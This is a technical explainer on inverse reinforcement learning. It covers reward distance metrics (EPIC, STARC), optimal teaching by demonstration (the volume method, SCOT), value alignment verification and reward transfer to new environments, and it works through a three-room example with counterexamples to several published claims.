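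It won't do to let both reward functions vary freely over everything equivalent to them and take the smallest distance. As Gleave and colleagues note, shrinking both towards zero would then bring any two rewards within any ε. Their own solution, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first converts each reward function to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

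Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions, and E is the average over these draws. The extra terms cancel any potential shaping. If shaping gives state s a potential of 5, it lowers both R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) by 5. The average is subtracted, so the two changes cancel. The potential of s′ likewise cancels against the term γR(s′, A, S′), and the last term removes constants.

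EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of moves, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is based on correlation, so it ignores the scale of the rewards. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for exact opposites and about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the policy loss is at most

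16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. K is the factor by which the coverage distribution may under-represent the moves that the two optimal policies make. The heart of the proof is the three-part split above, with an average error in place of the largest one, and K is the price of averaging. In exchange, the bound also holds for dynamics the learner has never seen, as long as the coverage includes the moves that matter there.

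The constants in the bound are large. The three rooms have 48 combinations of state, action and next state, if we count three actions in every state. With coverage spread evenly over them, K is 48 and the bound is about 4,300 times D. No learner can lose more than 9, so the bound adds no information until D falls below about 0.002. It is more useful as a proof that the loss goes to zero as the distance does than as a way to choose ε.

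EPIC is a better measure of how far a learned reward is from the true one. Gleave and colleagues tested it in a maze where a point has to get round a wall to a goal, using rewards learned by several methods. A reward fitted directly to reward labels was 0.036 from the true reward, and new policies trained on it scored −5.47, close to the −5.19 of policies trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned by adversarial IRL, which trains a policy and a reward together, were 0.57 and 0.78 away, even though the policies trained with them scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on those two rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

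The distance EPIC measures between two rewards depends heavily on which moves it compares them on. Gleave and colleagues, who proposed EPIC, built a reward called Mirage to make it fail. Mirage equals the true reward except near one remote state, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. On moves taken from an expert's behaviour, EPIC put Mirage 0.00005 from the true reward, because an optimal demonstrator avoids the places where the two differ. On a mixture of expert and random behaviour, the distance was 0.397. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4.

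Two simpler distances did worse in the same paper. The first correlates episode returns, and it fails when the starting state varies, because shaping can then make the distance almost any value between 0 and 1. The second adjusts one reward to be as close as possible to the other. For one pair of equivalent rewards, whose distance should be 0, the two methods gave 0.56 and 0.58.

### STARC: a distance tied to the ranking of policies

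Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound on loss is relative to the size of the reward, ‖R‖₂, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same return. Suppose two rewards for the three rooms both give a million for walking through door A and arriving in C, which never happens. If the coverage includes that move, the shared million largely determines the correlation, and the EPIC distance is close to zero even if the rewards disagree about everything the agent can do. EPIC can also give a positive distance between rewards that rank all policies identically.

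Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC, for standardised reward comparison. A STARC distance has three steps. It maps each reward R to a standard form c(R) that removes potential shaping and also any redistribution of reward among the possible next states. It divides c(R) by its size, which removes the scale. Then it measures the distance between the results. One choice of c is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

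where S′ is the next state according to the environment and V is the value function of some fixed policy, for instance one that acts at random.

In the three rooms, this is easy to compute. With a policy that picks doors at random, c(R) is each door's value minus the average value of the three doors, and zero inside the rooms. For the true reward, the door values 9, 4.5 and 0 become 4.5, 0 and −4.5. Divided by their Euclidean length they are 0.71, 0 and −0.71. Taking half the Euclidean distance between two such results gives a number from 0 to 1:

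| True rewards | Learned rewards | Euclidean distance | STARC distance | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | 1.12 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | (100, 0, 0) | 99 | 0.26 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | (1, 0, 0.9) | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0 |
| (1, 0.95, 0) | (0.96, 0.99, 0) | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| (0.01, 0.005, 0) | (−0.01, −0.005, 0) | 0.02 | 1 | 0.09 |

The correction is clearest in the bottom row, where the reversed reward is now as far from the true reward as possible. It had looked close only because the numbers were small.

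Skalse and colleagues prove two properties of every STARC distance d. Take two policies, π₁ and π₂, and suppose the learned reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. The first property, soundness, limits the damage from switching to π₂:

true return of π₁ − true return of π₂ ≤ U × (best true return − worst true return) × d,

where U is a constant that depends on the environment but not on the rewards. The second, completeness, says that some such switch always does damage of at least another constant, L, times the same product. A small STARC distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for all such switches to be nearly harmless, and the distance is zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

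This fixes most of the problems with closeness. Differences in units and shaping no longer count as errors, and a small distance limits the loss as a share of the range. The near-tie between A and B still leads to the wrong door at a distance of 0.04, but the loss is 5% of the range, which a small distance should allow.

Even with the repair, a learner can act well without its reward being close to the true one. Completeness concerns the worst switch between any two policies, whereas policy loss concerns only the policy the learner finally chooses. To the learner with (1, 0, 0.9), moving from door B to door C looks like an improvement, but it would reduce the true return by 4.5, half the range, which is why the learner's distance is 0.67. The learner never goes through either door, so this mistake does not add to its policy loss. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of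 regret, the return lost in such a switch, is fairly strong.

STARC also did better in their tests. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, its correlation with the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, a variant of EPIC from Wulfe and colleagues that accounts for the dynamics. In a continuous robot-arm task, however, the researchers had to estimate the distance from samples. They got about 0.90, on a scale that goes up to 2, for a shaped reward whose true distance was 0. The estimates still put the four rewards compared with the true one in the expected order, which is enough for comparing learners but not for checking whether a reward is within ε of the true one. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that STARC's value functions take much more computation than EPIC's sample averages,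 but that EPIC and DARD become unreliable when the sample contains few of the possible moves.

### What an optimal policy can certify

Even a perfect way to measure the distance between rewards would leave the first obstacle in place. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures this obstacle by the diameter of a group of rewards, which is the greatest distance between two rewards that produce the same data. If the diameter is small, any reward that fits the data is close to the true one. For optimal policies, Skalse and Abate prove that the largest diameter is above zero in every environment except one with a single state and two actions. They do not calculate it, but they expect it to be quite large in most cases, because rewards with the same optimal policies can rank the other policies very differently.

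In the three-room example, we can calculate how far apart rewards that fit the demonstrations can be. Once we remove constants and scale, every reward that isn't the same for all three doors is a point on a circle, and the rewards that make door A the only best choice fill a third of that circle. Two rewards near opposite ends of this arc are almost 0.87 apart. The true reward lies nearer one end, so a learner that picks arbitrarily among the rewards that fit can be up to 0.71 away from it. The learner's best choice is the middle of the arc, where B and C are equally bad, but this only guarantees a distance within 0.5. More demonstrations of door A can't improve that guarantee.

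Ties are again the exception. If doors A and B both give a reward of 1 and door C gives 0, a teacher who uses A and B but never C reveals the entire ranking of policies, because a policy's value depends only on how often it takes C. The STARC diameter is then zero. If the reward for B is lowered to 0.95, the teacher stops using B, and its behavior no longer shows that B is nearly as good as A.

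## Teaching the policy instead of the reward

Optimal demonstrations cannot bring a learner close to the true reward, but they can reduce its policy loss to zero. The learner's weights only have to lie in the feasible set of the teacher's policy, away from the edges. The teacher tries to achieve this with as few demonstrations as possible.

A set of demonstrations D gives the learner the same inequalities as the full policy, but only for the states that D visits:

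w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every pair (s, a) in D and every action b

Each inequality rules out half of the space of weights. No set of optimal demonstrations can rule out more than the full policy does, since every demonstration shows part of that policy. But a few well-chosen demonstrations often rule out just as much. For a teacher who wants zero policy loss, the problem is then to find the fewest demonstrations that leave the same feasible set as the full optimal policy.

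In the three-room example, a single walk through door A gives both of the policy's inequalities, so more walks add no information.

How much a demonstration shows about the reward usually depends on where it starts. In Brown and Niekum's six-cell grid, the agent walks around a grey cell to reach the exit. From some cells, the route around it is no longer than the route through it, so a demonstration that starts there shows only that grey is no better than white. From the top right corner, the detour takes two more steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that takes it must have a grey weight at least 2.539 times as negative as the white one. This demonstration alone leaves the same feasible set of reward weights as the whole policy.

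### Shrinking the volume

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, choose demonstrations by how much they shrink the feasible set. To estimate the set's volume, they assume that the weights lie in a cube, draw many weight vectors uniformly from it, and compute the fraction that satisfies every inequality so far. Their algorithm considers demonstrations from every possible start state, adds the one that reduces the volume most, and repeats until the volume falls below a threshold.

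The algorithm picks demonstrations that make sense to a human reader. On a map where two kinds of terrain carry equal penalties, it starts the walk at the most distant cell from which both routes to the goal are equally long. When one terrain carries a larger penalty, it moves the start to the point where the total penalties of the two routes balance. The choice between routes is close from these starts, so seeing which one the demonstrator takes tightly limits the weights, as the detour around the grey cell does. When Cakmak and Lopes drew the start states at random instead, the learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to perform as well on two of their tasks, and about eight times as many on the other two.

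People rarely find such demonstrations without help. Cakmak and Lopes recruited 80 people online to teach a simulated robot to navigate, and told half of them to look for paths where the alternatives were also good options. Seventeen of the 40 people given this advice produced an optimal set of demonstrations, compared with five of the 40 who weren't. On the task with unequal terrain, the average volume left was 0.54 without advice and 0.30 with it, compared with 0.0006 for the algorithm. The advice made a statistically significant difference to the volume in only one of the four tasks, which isn't surprising with ten people in each group.

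As a way of reaching a small policy loss, the method has three faults, all of which Brown and Niekum point out.

The threshold limits volume, not policy loss. Suppose we add a one-way corridor from room B to room C and let the agent sometimes start in B. The teacher, who gets 0.5 per step in B and nothing in C, stays in B. The full policy now gives w_A ≥ w_B ≥ w_C, which leaves a sixth of the cube, while a demonstration through door A leaves a third. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm never finishes, because no optimal demonstration can get the volume below a sixth. With a threshold of 0.4, it stops after the demonstration through door A, and a learner that wrongly puts C above B will take the corridor and lose 4.5 whenever it starts in B. A threshold of 0.2 works, but the teacher has to know these volumes in advance to choose it, and the right value is different in every environment.

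Volumes are also hard to estimate, because exact computation is intractable in general and sampling becomes unreliable as the number of features grows. Suppose an optimal policy reveals the complete ranking of eight features. The weights with that ranking fill 1/40,320 of the cube, so on average only about 0.25 of 10,000 random samples will land there. The estimated volume will probably reach zero while the teacher still has more to show.

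The algorithm also fails when two actions are equally good in the same state. Demonstrating both confines the weights to a flat slice of the cube, which has zero volume however much else is still unknown. In one of Brown and Niekum's grids, the algorithm computes zero uncertainty although it has shown nothing about the relative rewards of the red and grey cells and has never demonstrated from the upper right corner. Worse, its selection rule leads it to this failure, because once it has visited a state with a tie, the next demonstration that reduces the volume most is always the one that returns there and takes the other action.

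### Covering the constraints

Brown and Niekum's alternative, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), lists the inequalities that define the feasible set and looks for a small set of demonstrations that together contain all of them. It doesn't measure volume. This is an instance of set cover, the standard computer science problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that every item is in at least one of them. Here the items are inequalities, and each possible demonstration is a set of them.

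The algorithm has five steps.

1. Find the optimal policy for the true weights, and compute the feature counts μ(s, a) that follow from taking each action once and then returning to the policy. They satisfy μ(s, a) = φ(s) + γ × (expected feature counts from the next state), so this is no harder than evaluating one policy.
2. Subtract to get the vector μ(s, a) − μ(s, b) for each optimal action a and each alternative b. Each vector defines one inequality.
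3. Remove the redundant inequalities, those that the others already imply. A linear program checks each one by dropping it and testing whether any weights that satisfy the rest would violate it.
4. Follow the policy from each start state to generate candidate demonstrations, and record which of the remaining inequalities each candidate contains. If the policy never randomises, one candidate per start state is enough.
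5. Pick the candidate that covers the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

In the building with the corridor, step 2 gives (9, −9, 0) for door A against door B, (9, 0, −9) for door A against door C, and (0, 9, −9) for staying in B against taking the corridor. Step 3 removes the second vector because it is the sum of the other two: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The walk from the start state covers one of the remaining inequalities, and a demonstration of staying in room B covers the other. SCOT picks both demonstrations and stops, without a threshold.

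The algorithm always stops, because every inequality comes from an optimal action in some state, so demonstrating all the optimal actions would cover every inequality. It solves only one reinforcement learning problem, at the beginning, whereas a brute-force search would have to run an IRL algorithm on every possible set of demonstrations.

Brown and Niekum compared the methods in their 2019 conference paper, on 20 random grids of 9 by 9 cells. Each cell had one of eight features, and each demonstration was a single state-action pair. The learner took the most likely reward under Bayesian IRL, which assigns probabilities to reward functions, and acted on it. The averages were:

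| Method | State-action pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10,000 samples | 3.85 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Random optimal pairs | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 |

Brown and Niekum ran the volume method without a threshold, stopping it when no further demonstration reduced the estimated volume. It ran for nearly three hours and still stopped too early. SCOT took about a second and taught almost the whole policy. Dropping the redundant inequalities cut the number of pairs by about three quarters.

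Random pairs from the optimal policy, about as many as SCOT uses, reduced the loss to 0.015. So most of the gap in loss between SCOT and the volume method comes from the number of pairs each provides. SCOT's selection of pairs matters more for the share of wrong actions, which it lowers from 10.1% to 0.7%, though many of the mistakes it prevents would add very little to the loss.

A learner can't use SCOT, because SCOT needs the optimal policy as input, but it does provide a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions. On 100 random 10 by 10 grids, Brown and Niekum compared several strategies for choosing questions with the sequence SCOT would have shown. Asking about the state where the learner risked the largest loss came close to SCOT, while asking about the state where it was least sure of the action ended up no better than asking at random.

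### A fitting reward that loses

SCOT leads the learner to the feasible set of the optimal policy. Brown and Niekum state in Proposition 1 that every reward in that set has zero policy loss, as long as the reward is not the same in every state.

In the three rooms, a reward of 0 in the start state and 1 in every room is a counterexample. It isn't constant, and it satisfies w_A ≥ w_B and w_A ≥ w_C, with equality in both. But it makes all three doors worth 9 to the learner. Brown and Niekum assume that an agent with several optimal actions gives each the same probability, so this learner picks a door at random and gets an average true return of (9 + 4.5 + 0)/3 = 4.5. Its policy loss is therefore 4.5, not zero. If it broke ties by always taking the last door, it would lose all 9.

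The proposition is wrong because a reward in the feasible set may have more than one optimal policy. The teacher's policy is optimal for every reward in the set, but the learner may follow any other policy that is also optimal. Excluding constant rewards removes only the most obvious case, since the other rewards on the boundary of the cone have the same problem.

How much this matters depends on how the learner picks its reward. If the cone has volume, its edges take up none of it, so a learner that draws weights at random from inside the cone will practically never land on an edge. This is probably why the losses in the experiment were so small. A learner that favours simple rewards is more likely to choose a reward on an edge, because a reward of 1 in every room is about as simple as a reward gets.

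The proposition needs strict inequalities. In the three rooms, w_A > w_B and w_A > w_C exclude every reward that makes another door as good as door A, and any learner whose weights satisfy them loses nothing, however it breaks ties. The demonstrations don't have to change; the learner only has to interpret "the teacher took door A" as "door A is strictly the best". If the teacher's optimal action is unique in every state, a redundant inequality is a sum of positive multiples of the others, so it becomes strict when they do.

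Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) nearly supply this repair in *Value Alignment Verification*. They identify the same problem at the edge of the feasible set and define a smaller set, the aligned reward set, which contains the rewards whose optimal policies are all optimal under the true reward. Their Lemma 1 shows that a reward with weights w is in this set if w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0 for every state s, every action a that is optimal under the true reward, and every action b that is not.

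This settles the three-room example, where the true reward has no ties that matter. With ties, the lemma fails. Suppose the start state has one door to room A, which gives a reward of 1, and another to a hallway, from which the agent must go on to B or C, which both give 0.5. The teacher takes door A, and its policy in the hallway is to enter B. Every action in the hallway is optimal, so the lemma imposes no condition there. The only condition is that door A beat going through the hallway to B, which means 9w_A > 8.1w_B. A learner with weights (1, 0.5, 100) on A, B and C meets this condition, but it goes through the hallway to C, for a true return of 4.05 and a loss of 4.95.

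The proof fails where it claims that the teacher's policy must be optimal under the learner's reward. The inequalities only compare good actions with bad ones, so the learner can still prefer one good action to another. If that preference is strong enough in the hallway, a different action becomes best at the start. The proof can be fixed by requiring the learner's weights to give equality wherever the teacher's optimal actions tie and strict inequality everywhere else. Then no single deviation from the teacher's policy improves the return under the learner's reward, so the policy is optimal under that reward too. Every action that is suboptimal for the teacher is strictly worse under the learner's reward, so the learner never takes one. Skalse and colleagues use the same condition for optimality-preserving transformations, stated here in terms of feature counts.

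The inequalities can also be used to test an agent. Brown and colleagues wanted something like a driving test, a short list of questions that shows whether an agent will behave well by the tester's standards. If the agent can state preferences between trajectories, two questions are enough in the three rooms. The tester asks whether it prefers the walk to A over the walk to B, and whether it prefers the walk to A over the walk to C. An agent that ranks B and C in the wrong order still passes, as it should, because the test is of the policy. Two preference questions are also enough in a small island grid where a robot has to reach a goal without entering the water.

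If the tester can only watch what the agent does, no finite test is conclusive. An agent that picks at random among three doors has a one in 59,049 chance of choosing door A ten times in a row, and nothing in those ten choices would distinguish it from an agent that prefers A. The guarantees therefore rest on the assumption that the agent chooses the best action for some fixed reward.

Brown and colleagues also tried the approach in a driving simulator, where the tester's reward isn't written down, so they had to extract the questions from preferences. With a simulated tester, one six-question test, selected from 100 preferences, classified every agent correctly. In a pilot study with preferences from real people, accuracy was 72%.

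### How few demonstrations?

Brown and Niekum state a second guarantee for SCOT, that it is a "(1 − 1/e)-approximation" to the minimum number of demonstrations, where 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. This can't be literally right, because no complete set of demonstrations is 63% of the size of the smallest complete set. Inverting the ratio, so that SCOT uses at most 1/0.63 ≈ 1.58 times the minimum, doesn't fix the claim either.

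Suppose the feasible set has 14 inequalities that the teacher must cover. Three demonstrations cover eight, four and two of them, without overlap. Two other demonstrations each cover half of each group, or seven inequalities, and together they cover all 14. SCOT first picks the demonstration that covers eight. Of the six inequalities left, it picks the demonstration that covers four over the two that cover three each. It then picks the demonstration that covers the last two over those that cover one each. SCOT therefore uses three demonstrations when two would be enough. With 2,046 inequalities in the same pattern, it uses ten, five times the minimum.

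The factor 1 − 1/e applies when a teacher may give only a fixed number of demonstrations and wants to cover as much as possible. The greedy choice then covers at least 63% of what the best choice of the same number would. Cakmak and Lopes apply the factor to the volume that a greedy set of demonstrations removes, which is correct for deterministic policies. It does not apply to SCOT, which requires 100% coverage and minimises the number of demonstrations.

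For that problem, the greedy method uses at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m times the minimum number of demonstrations, where m is the largest number of inequalities that any one demonstration covers. The sum grows like the natural logarithm of m. A single state-action pair with four available actions covers at most three inequalities, so the factor is about 1.83. A demonstration of 20 steps could cover 60, for a factor of about 4.7. These are worst cases, and nothing in the experiment suggests that SCOT came close to them.

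A more sophisticated algorithm can't do much better in general. Dinur and Steurer proved in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013) that getting within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n of the minimum is NP-hard for every positive ε, where n is the number of items to cover. An efficient algorithm with a constant factor would therefore imply P = NP.

That theorem is about set cover, and it doesn't show that teaching produces the hard cases. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) shows that it does for a learner that copies actions instead of inferring a reward. This learner gives each action in a state a score, w·φ(s, a), and takes the action with the highest score. It doesn't plan, and its weights describe the policy directly. A demonstration of action a in state s means w·(φ(s, a) − φ(s, b)) > 0 for every other action b. These are SCOT's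 inequalities with the action's features in place of feature counts. They are already strict, so the problem with edges doesn't arise, but the teacher can only teach policies that never randomise.

The proof turns any set cover problem into a teaching problem. Each set becomes a state, and each item becomes an inequality that the others don't imply. Demonstrating the right action in a state covers the items in its set, so the smallest group of states that teaches the policy corresponds to the smallest group of sets that covers every item. The same construction works for a learner that infers rewards. Imagine a building with many start states, where each start state has one best door and one worse door for every item in its set. The rooms' features make the feature counts differ by the required vectors. Finding the smallest set of demonstrations in this building is as hard as set cover, so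 SCOT can't guarantee a set within a constant factor of the smallest unless P = NP.

A later paper by the same researchers, *On the Complexity of Teaching a Family of Linear Behavior Cloning Learners*, relates the difficulty to the number of actions. With two actions, each demonstration gives one inequality, so the smallest set is easy to find. With three, each demonstration covers at most two inequalities, and standard matching algorithms still find the smallest cover efficiently. The problem becomes NP-hard at four actions, not at three as the paper states. The paper also gives its greedy algorithm's factor as log(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions. With three actions this is about 0.69, which is impossible for the same reason as 0.63. The sum above gives 1.5 instead.

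Despite this hardness, a small teaching set can exist, and a teacher can find it. Bharti and colleagues use a game with six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The player must take the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of these if there is a tie. Two of the 15,624 possible boards are enough to teach this rule to a learner that sees only each diamond's slot number and number of edges. On the first board, the best diamond is in slot 1 and a diamond with one edge fewer is in slot 6, so the learner can infer that one extra edge outweighs being five slots further right. On the second, two diamonds tie for the most edges and the player takes the one on the right. Both are close decisions, like the ones that Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm picked.

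A teacher who only wants the learner to have the right policy could have it copy actions instead of learning a reward. Bharti and colleagues argue that copying is the natural choice when a helpful teacher is available, because the learner then has no planning to do. Whether it is better depends on the features. A learner that copies actions cell by cell would need a demonstration in each of the 81 cells of Brown and Niekum's grids, while the reward learner needed about 17, because it could work out the other actions by planning. It planned using the layout of the grid it was taught in, which SCOT also used to compute the feature counts.

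## Why a reward with the right policy can fail in a new environment

A learner with zero policy loss acts perfectly in the environment where the teacher taught it, but it can fail at transfer, which means using a reward learned in one environment to choose behaviour in another. In the three rooms, one small change to the doors is enough to make such a learner fail.

### A locked door and a pair of swapped doors

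Suppose a learner gives rooms A, B and C the rewards (1, 0, 0.5). These fit every optimal demonstration because A is still the best room, so the learner takes door A and loses nothing. If door A is then locked, the best remaining choice is door B, which is worth 4.5 under the true reward. The learner goes to C instead, where it expects 4.5 and gets 0, so its policy loss is 4.5. It planned correctly but had B and C in the wrong order. That order did not affect the teacher's behaviour while door A was open, so the demonstrations gave the learner no evidence about it.

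Now suppose that all the doors open, but two have been swapped, so that door A leads to room C and door C leads to room A. This time the learner has the shaped reward from the earlier table, stored by state and action. The reward is 9, 0 and −9 for going through doors A, B and C, and 0, 0.5 and 1 for a step in rooms A, B and C. In the original building, these rewards give every door its true value. After the swap, the learner computes 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 for door A, 4.5 for door B and −9 + 0.9 × 0 = −9 for door C. It therefore takes door A into room C and gets a true return of 0, when door C would have given it 9.

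The reward of 9 at door A came from the potential of room A. Since door A always led to room A, the learner could treat a reward for arriving in the room as a reward for using the door.

If the learner had also stored the next state, the same shaping would have transferred. Using door A would give a reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9 if the agent arrived in A and 0.9 × (−10) = −9 if it arrived in C. After the swap, door A would be worth −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0 and door C would be worth 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9, which are the true values. Potential shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged in every environment only if the shaping reward depends on where the agent actually arrives.

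This condition is easy to overlook in a single environment. Cao and colleagues point out that letting the reward depend on the next state adds no generality there, because we can average over the possible next states to get a reward that depends only on the state and action. But that average uses the environment's transition probabilities, so it can be wrong if those probabilities change.

The policy losses in the three buildings are:

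| Learner | Original | Door A locked | Doors A and C swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies "take door A" | 0 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Rewards (1, 0, 0.5) on rooms | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Shaped reward on states and actions | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Same shaping, with next states | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that passes one transfer test may still fail another. The learner that ranks B and C in the wrong order handles the swap perfectly, because its rewards are attached to the rooms. The learner with the shaped reward handles the locked door, because shaping preserves the differences in value between all the doors.

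### The transfer theorem

The learner in the last row needed a reward for using door A and arriving in C, which never happened during the teaching. By luck, its reward had the value that the potentials imply, but a value of a million would have fitted the demonstrations equally well.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let R₁ be the true reward, which may depend on the state, the action and the next state. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the transition probabilities in the teaching environment and in a new one, and choose any number L(s, a) for each state and action. Then there is a reward R₂ such that

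- under τ₁, R₂ has the same average as R₁ for every state and action;
- under τ₂, R₂ has the average L(s, a) for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed.

Because the averages match under τ₁, both rewards give the same Q-values in the teaching environment. We therefore cannot distinguish the rewards using data that depend on them only through those Q-values, including the complete optimal policy. But in the new environment, the expected reward of every changed action can take any value.

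The proof treats each state and action separately. The unknowns are the rewards for the possible next states, which must satisfy two linear equations, one weighting them by τ₁ and the other by τ₂. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

For example, suppose a fourth door leads to A or C with equal probability, and the true reward for going through it is 0. In the new building, it leads to A 60% of the time. A learner could assign a reward of 500 for arriving in A through this door and −500 for arriving in C. The average reward is 0 in the old building and 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 500 = 100 in the new one. If the probability of reaching A rose only to 51%, the rewards would have to be 5,000 and −5,000 to produce the same average. A limit on the size of rewards therefore gives some protection against small changes, but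 the theorem assumes no such limit.

The theorem depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this freedom disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action. But potential shaping remains. In a deterministic environment, the state and action determine the next state, so a reward that depends only on them can still contain any potential shaping. This is how the learner failed when the doors were swapped. Leaving the next state out of the reward also assumes that the teacher cares about it only as far as the state and action determine it.

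### Rewards on states alone

If the problem is that the learned reward depends on actions, one remedy is to make it depend only on states, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) recommend in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call a learned reward "disentangled" if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward in every environment of a given set.

Their example of an entangled reward resembles the swapped doors. An agent travels from a start state to A or B and back, gaining 1 on each return from A and losing 1 on each return from B. A learner that assigns these rewards to the outward actions behaves perfectly until those actions swap destinations. It then visits B on every trip and loses 1 each time.

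Without a restriction, the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues learns the expert's advantage function, which is each action's Q-value minus the value of the state. For an optimal policy in the three rooms, the advantages are 0, −4.5 and −9 at the doors and 0 inside the rooms. An agent that maximises this reward after the swap still takes door A, much as a behaviour-cloned agent would.

Fu and colleagues give conditions under which a reward on states escapes the problem:

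1. The true reward depends only on the state.
2. The learned reward also depends only on the state.
3. In the teaching environment, the learned Q-values differ from the true ones by at most one number per state.
4. Every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both from some third state in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

They conclude that the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant, so it transfers to any dynamics.

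The third condition requires much more than the right optimal policy. In the three rooms, the true Q-values of the doors are 9, 4.5 and 0, while a learner with rewards (1, 0, 0.5) has 9, 0 and 4.5. Fu and colleagues can assume that the Q-values match because their expert is entropy-regularised, which means it earns a bonus for randomness. It takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so its choice probabilities reveal the gaps between the actions' Q-values. A teacher who always takes door A doesn't reveal these gaps, so storing rewards by room prevents the failure with the swapped doors but not the one with the locked door.

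The fourth condition matters too. In the example with three rooms, nothing leads back to the start state, so that state is not linked to the others. A learner could give it a reward of 2 and have every other reward right. The error doesn't affect the agent's choice of door in the original building, because the agent collects the 2 once whichever door it takes. If a new building lets the agent wait at the start, the learner values waiting forever at 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 and taking door A at 2 + 9 = 11. The agent therefore waits forever and loses the true value of 9 it would have got from door A.

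Cao and colleagues show that linked states aren't always enough, because the actions must also make a difference. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, where the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Whatever the agent does, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.75 and to state 1 otherwise. The two states are linked, but the expert can't influence where it goes, so it picks actions at random. A learner with the reversed reward, −1 in state 1, fits this behaviour perfectly. In a new environment where the agent can remain in state 1, that learner keeps leaving it and loses about 4.8, whereas staying would earn about 10.

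Cao and colleagues give an exact condition under which the expert's policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant. The condition is that if each state is assigned a number so that, in every state, all actions lead to the same expected number, then all the numbers must be equal. When transitions are deterministic, this condition is equivalent to the linking condition.

Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward which transfers to all dynamics must depend only on the state. The shaped reward that includes next states is a counterexample, but the converse holds for rewards that depend only on states and actions. If all actions lead to the same next state, they can differ only in their immediate reward. A reward that varied between actions would then favor some of them, while a true reward that depends only on the state would not.

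Restricting the reward to states helped a great deal in experiments by Fu and colleagues. They trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. New policies trained for the altered body, using a state-only reward learned on the original one, scored 130.3, while the copied policy scored −58.8. The learned reward was useful but far from perfect, since policies trained on the true reward scored 315.5.

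### How far the new environment may differ

When rewards depend on states and actions, even an entropy-regularised expert's policy determines the reward only up to potential shaping. Whether a change to the reward counts as shaping depends on the environment, because shaping uses the potential of the next state, which depends on where each action leads. An error in the learned reward can therefore have no effect on behaviour in the old environment but change it in a new one.

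Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines or planes to more dimensions. They compare the set of shaping changes in one environment with the set in another. If the two sets coincide, the largest angle θ is zero. If the learned reward explains the expert's behaviour perfectly, its loss in the new environment is at most

(2/η) × D² × sin²θ

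Here D is the greatest distance between two rewards that the learner considers possible, and η depends on the regularisation. Villin and colleagues express the same condition using identifiable subspaces, the directions in which changing the reward affects behaviour. A reward learned in one environment transfers to another only if their identifiable subspaces overlap enough.

A small angle is not enough by itself, because D can be large. If we count one reward value per door and one per room, swapping doors A and C gives a largest angle of only about 13 degrees. But the shaped reward is 12.8 from the true one, so after the swap about 12.8 × sin 13° ≈ 2.8 of that distance is no longer harmless shaping.

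Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report, from their earlier work, that a reward transfers exactly to every environment near the original only if the learner knows it up to a constant. A single regularised expert cannot identify the reward this precisely unless something else restricts the possible rewards. However, their bound implies that small changes to the environment can still lead to only small losses.

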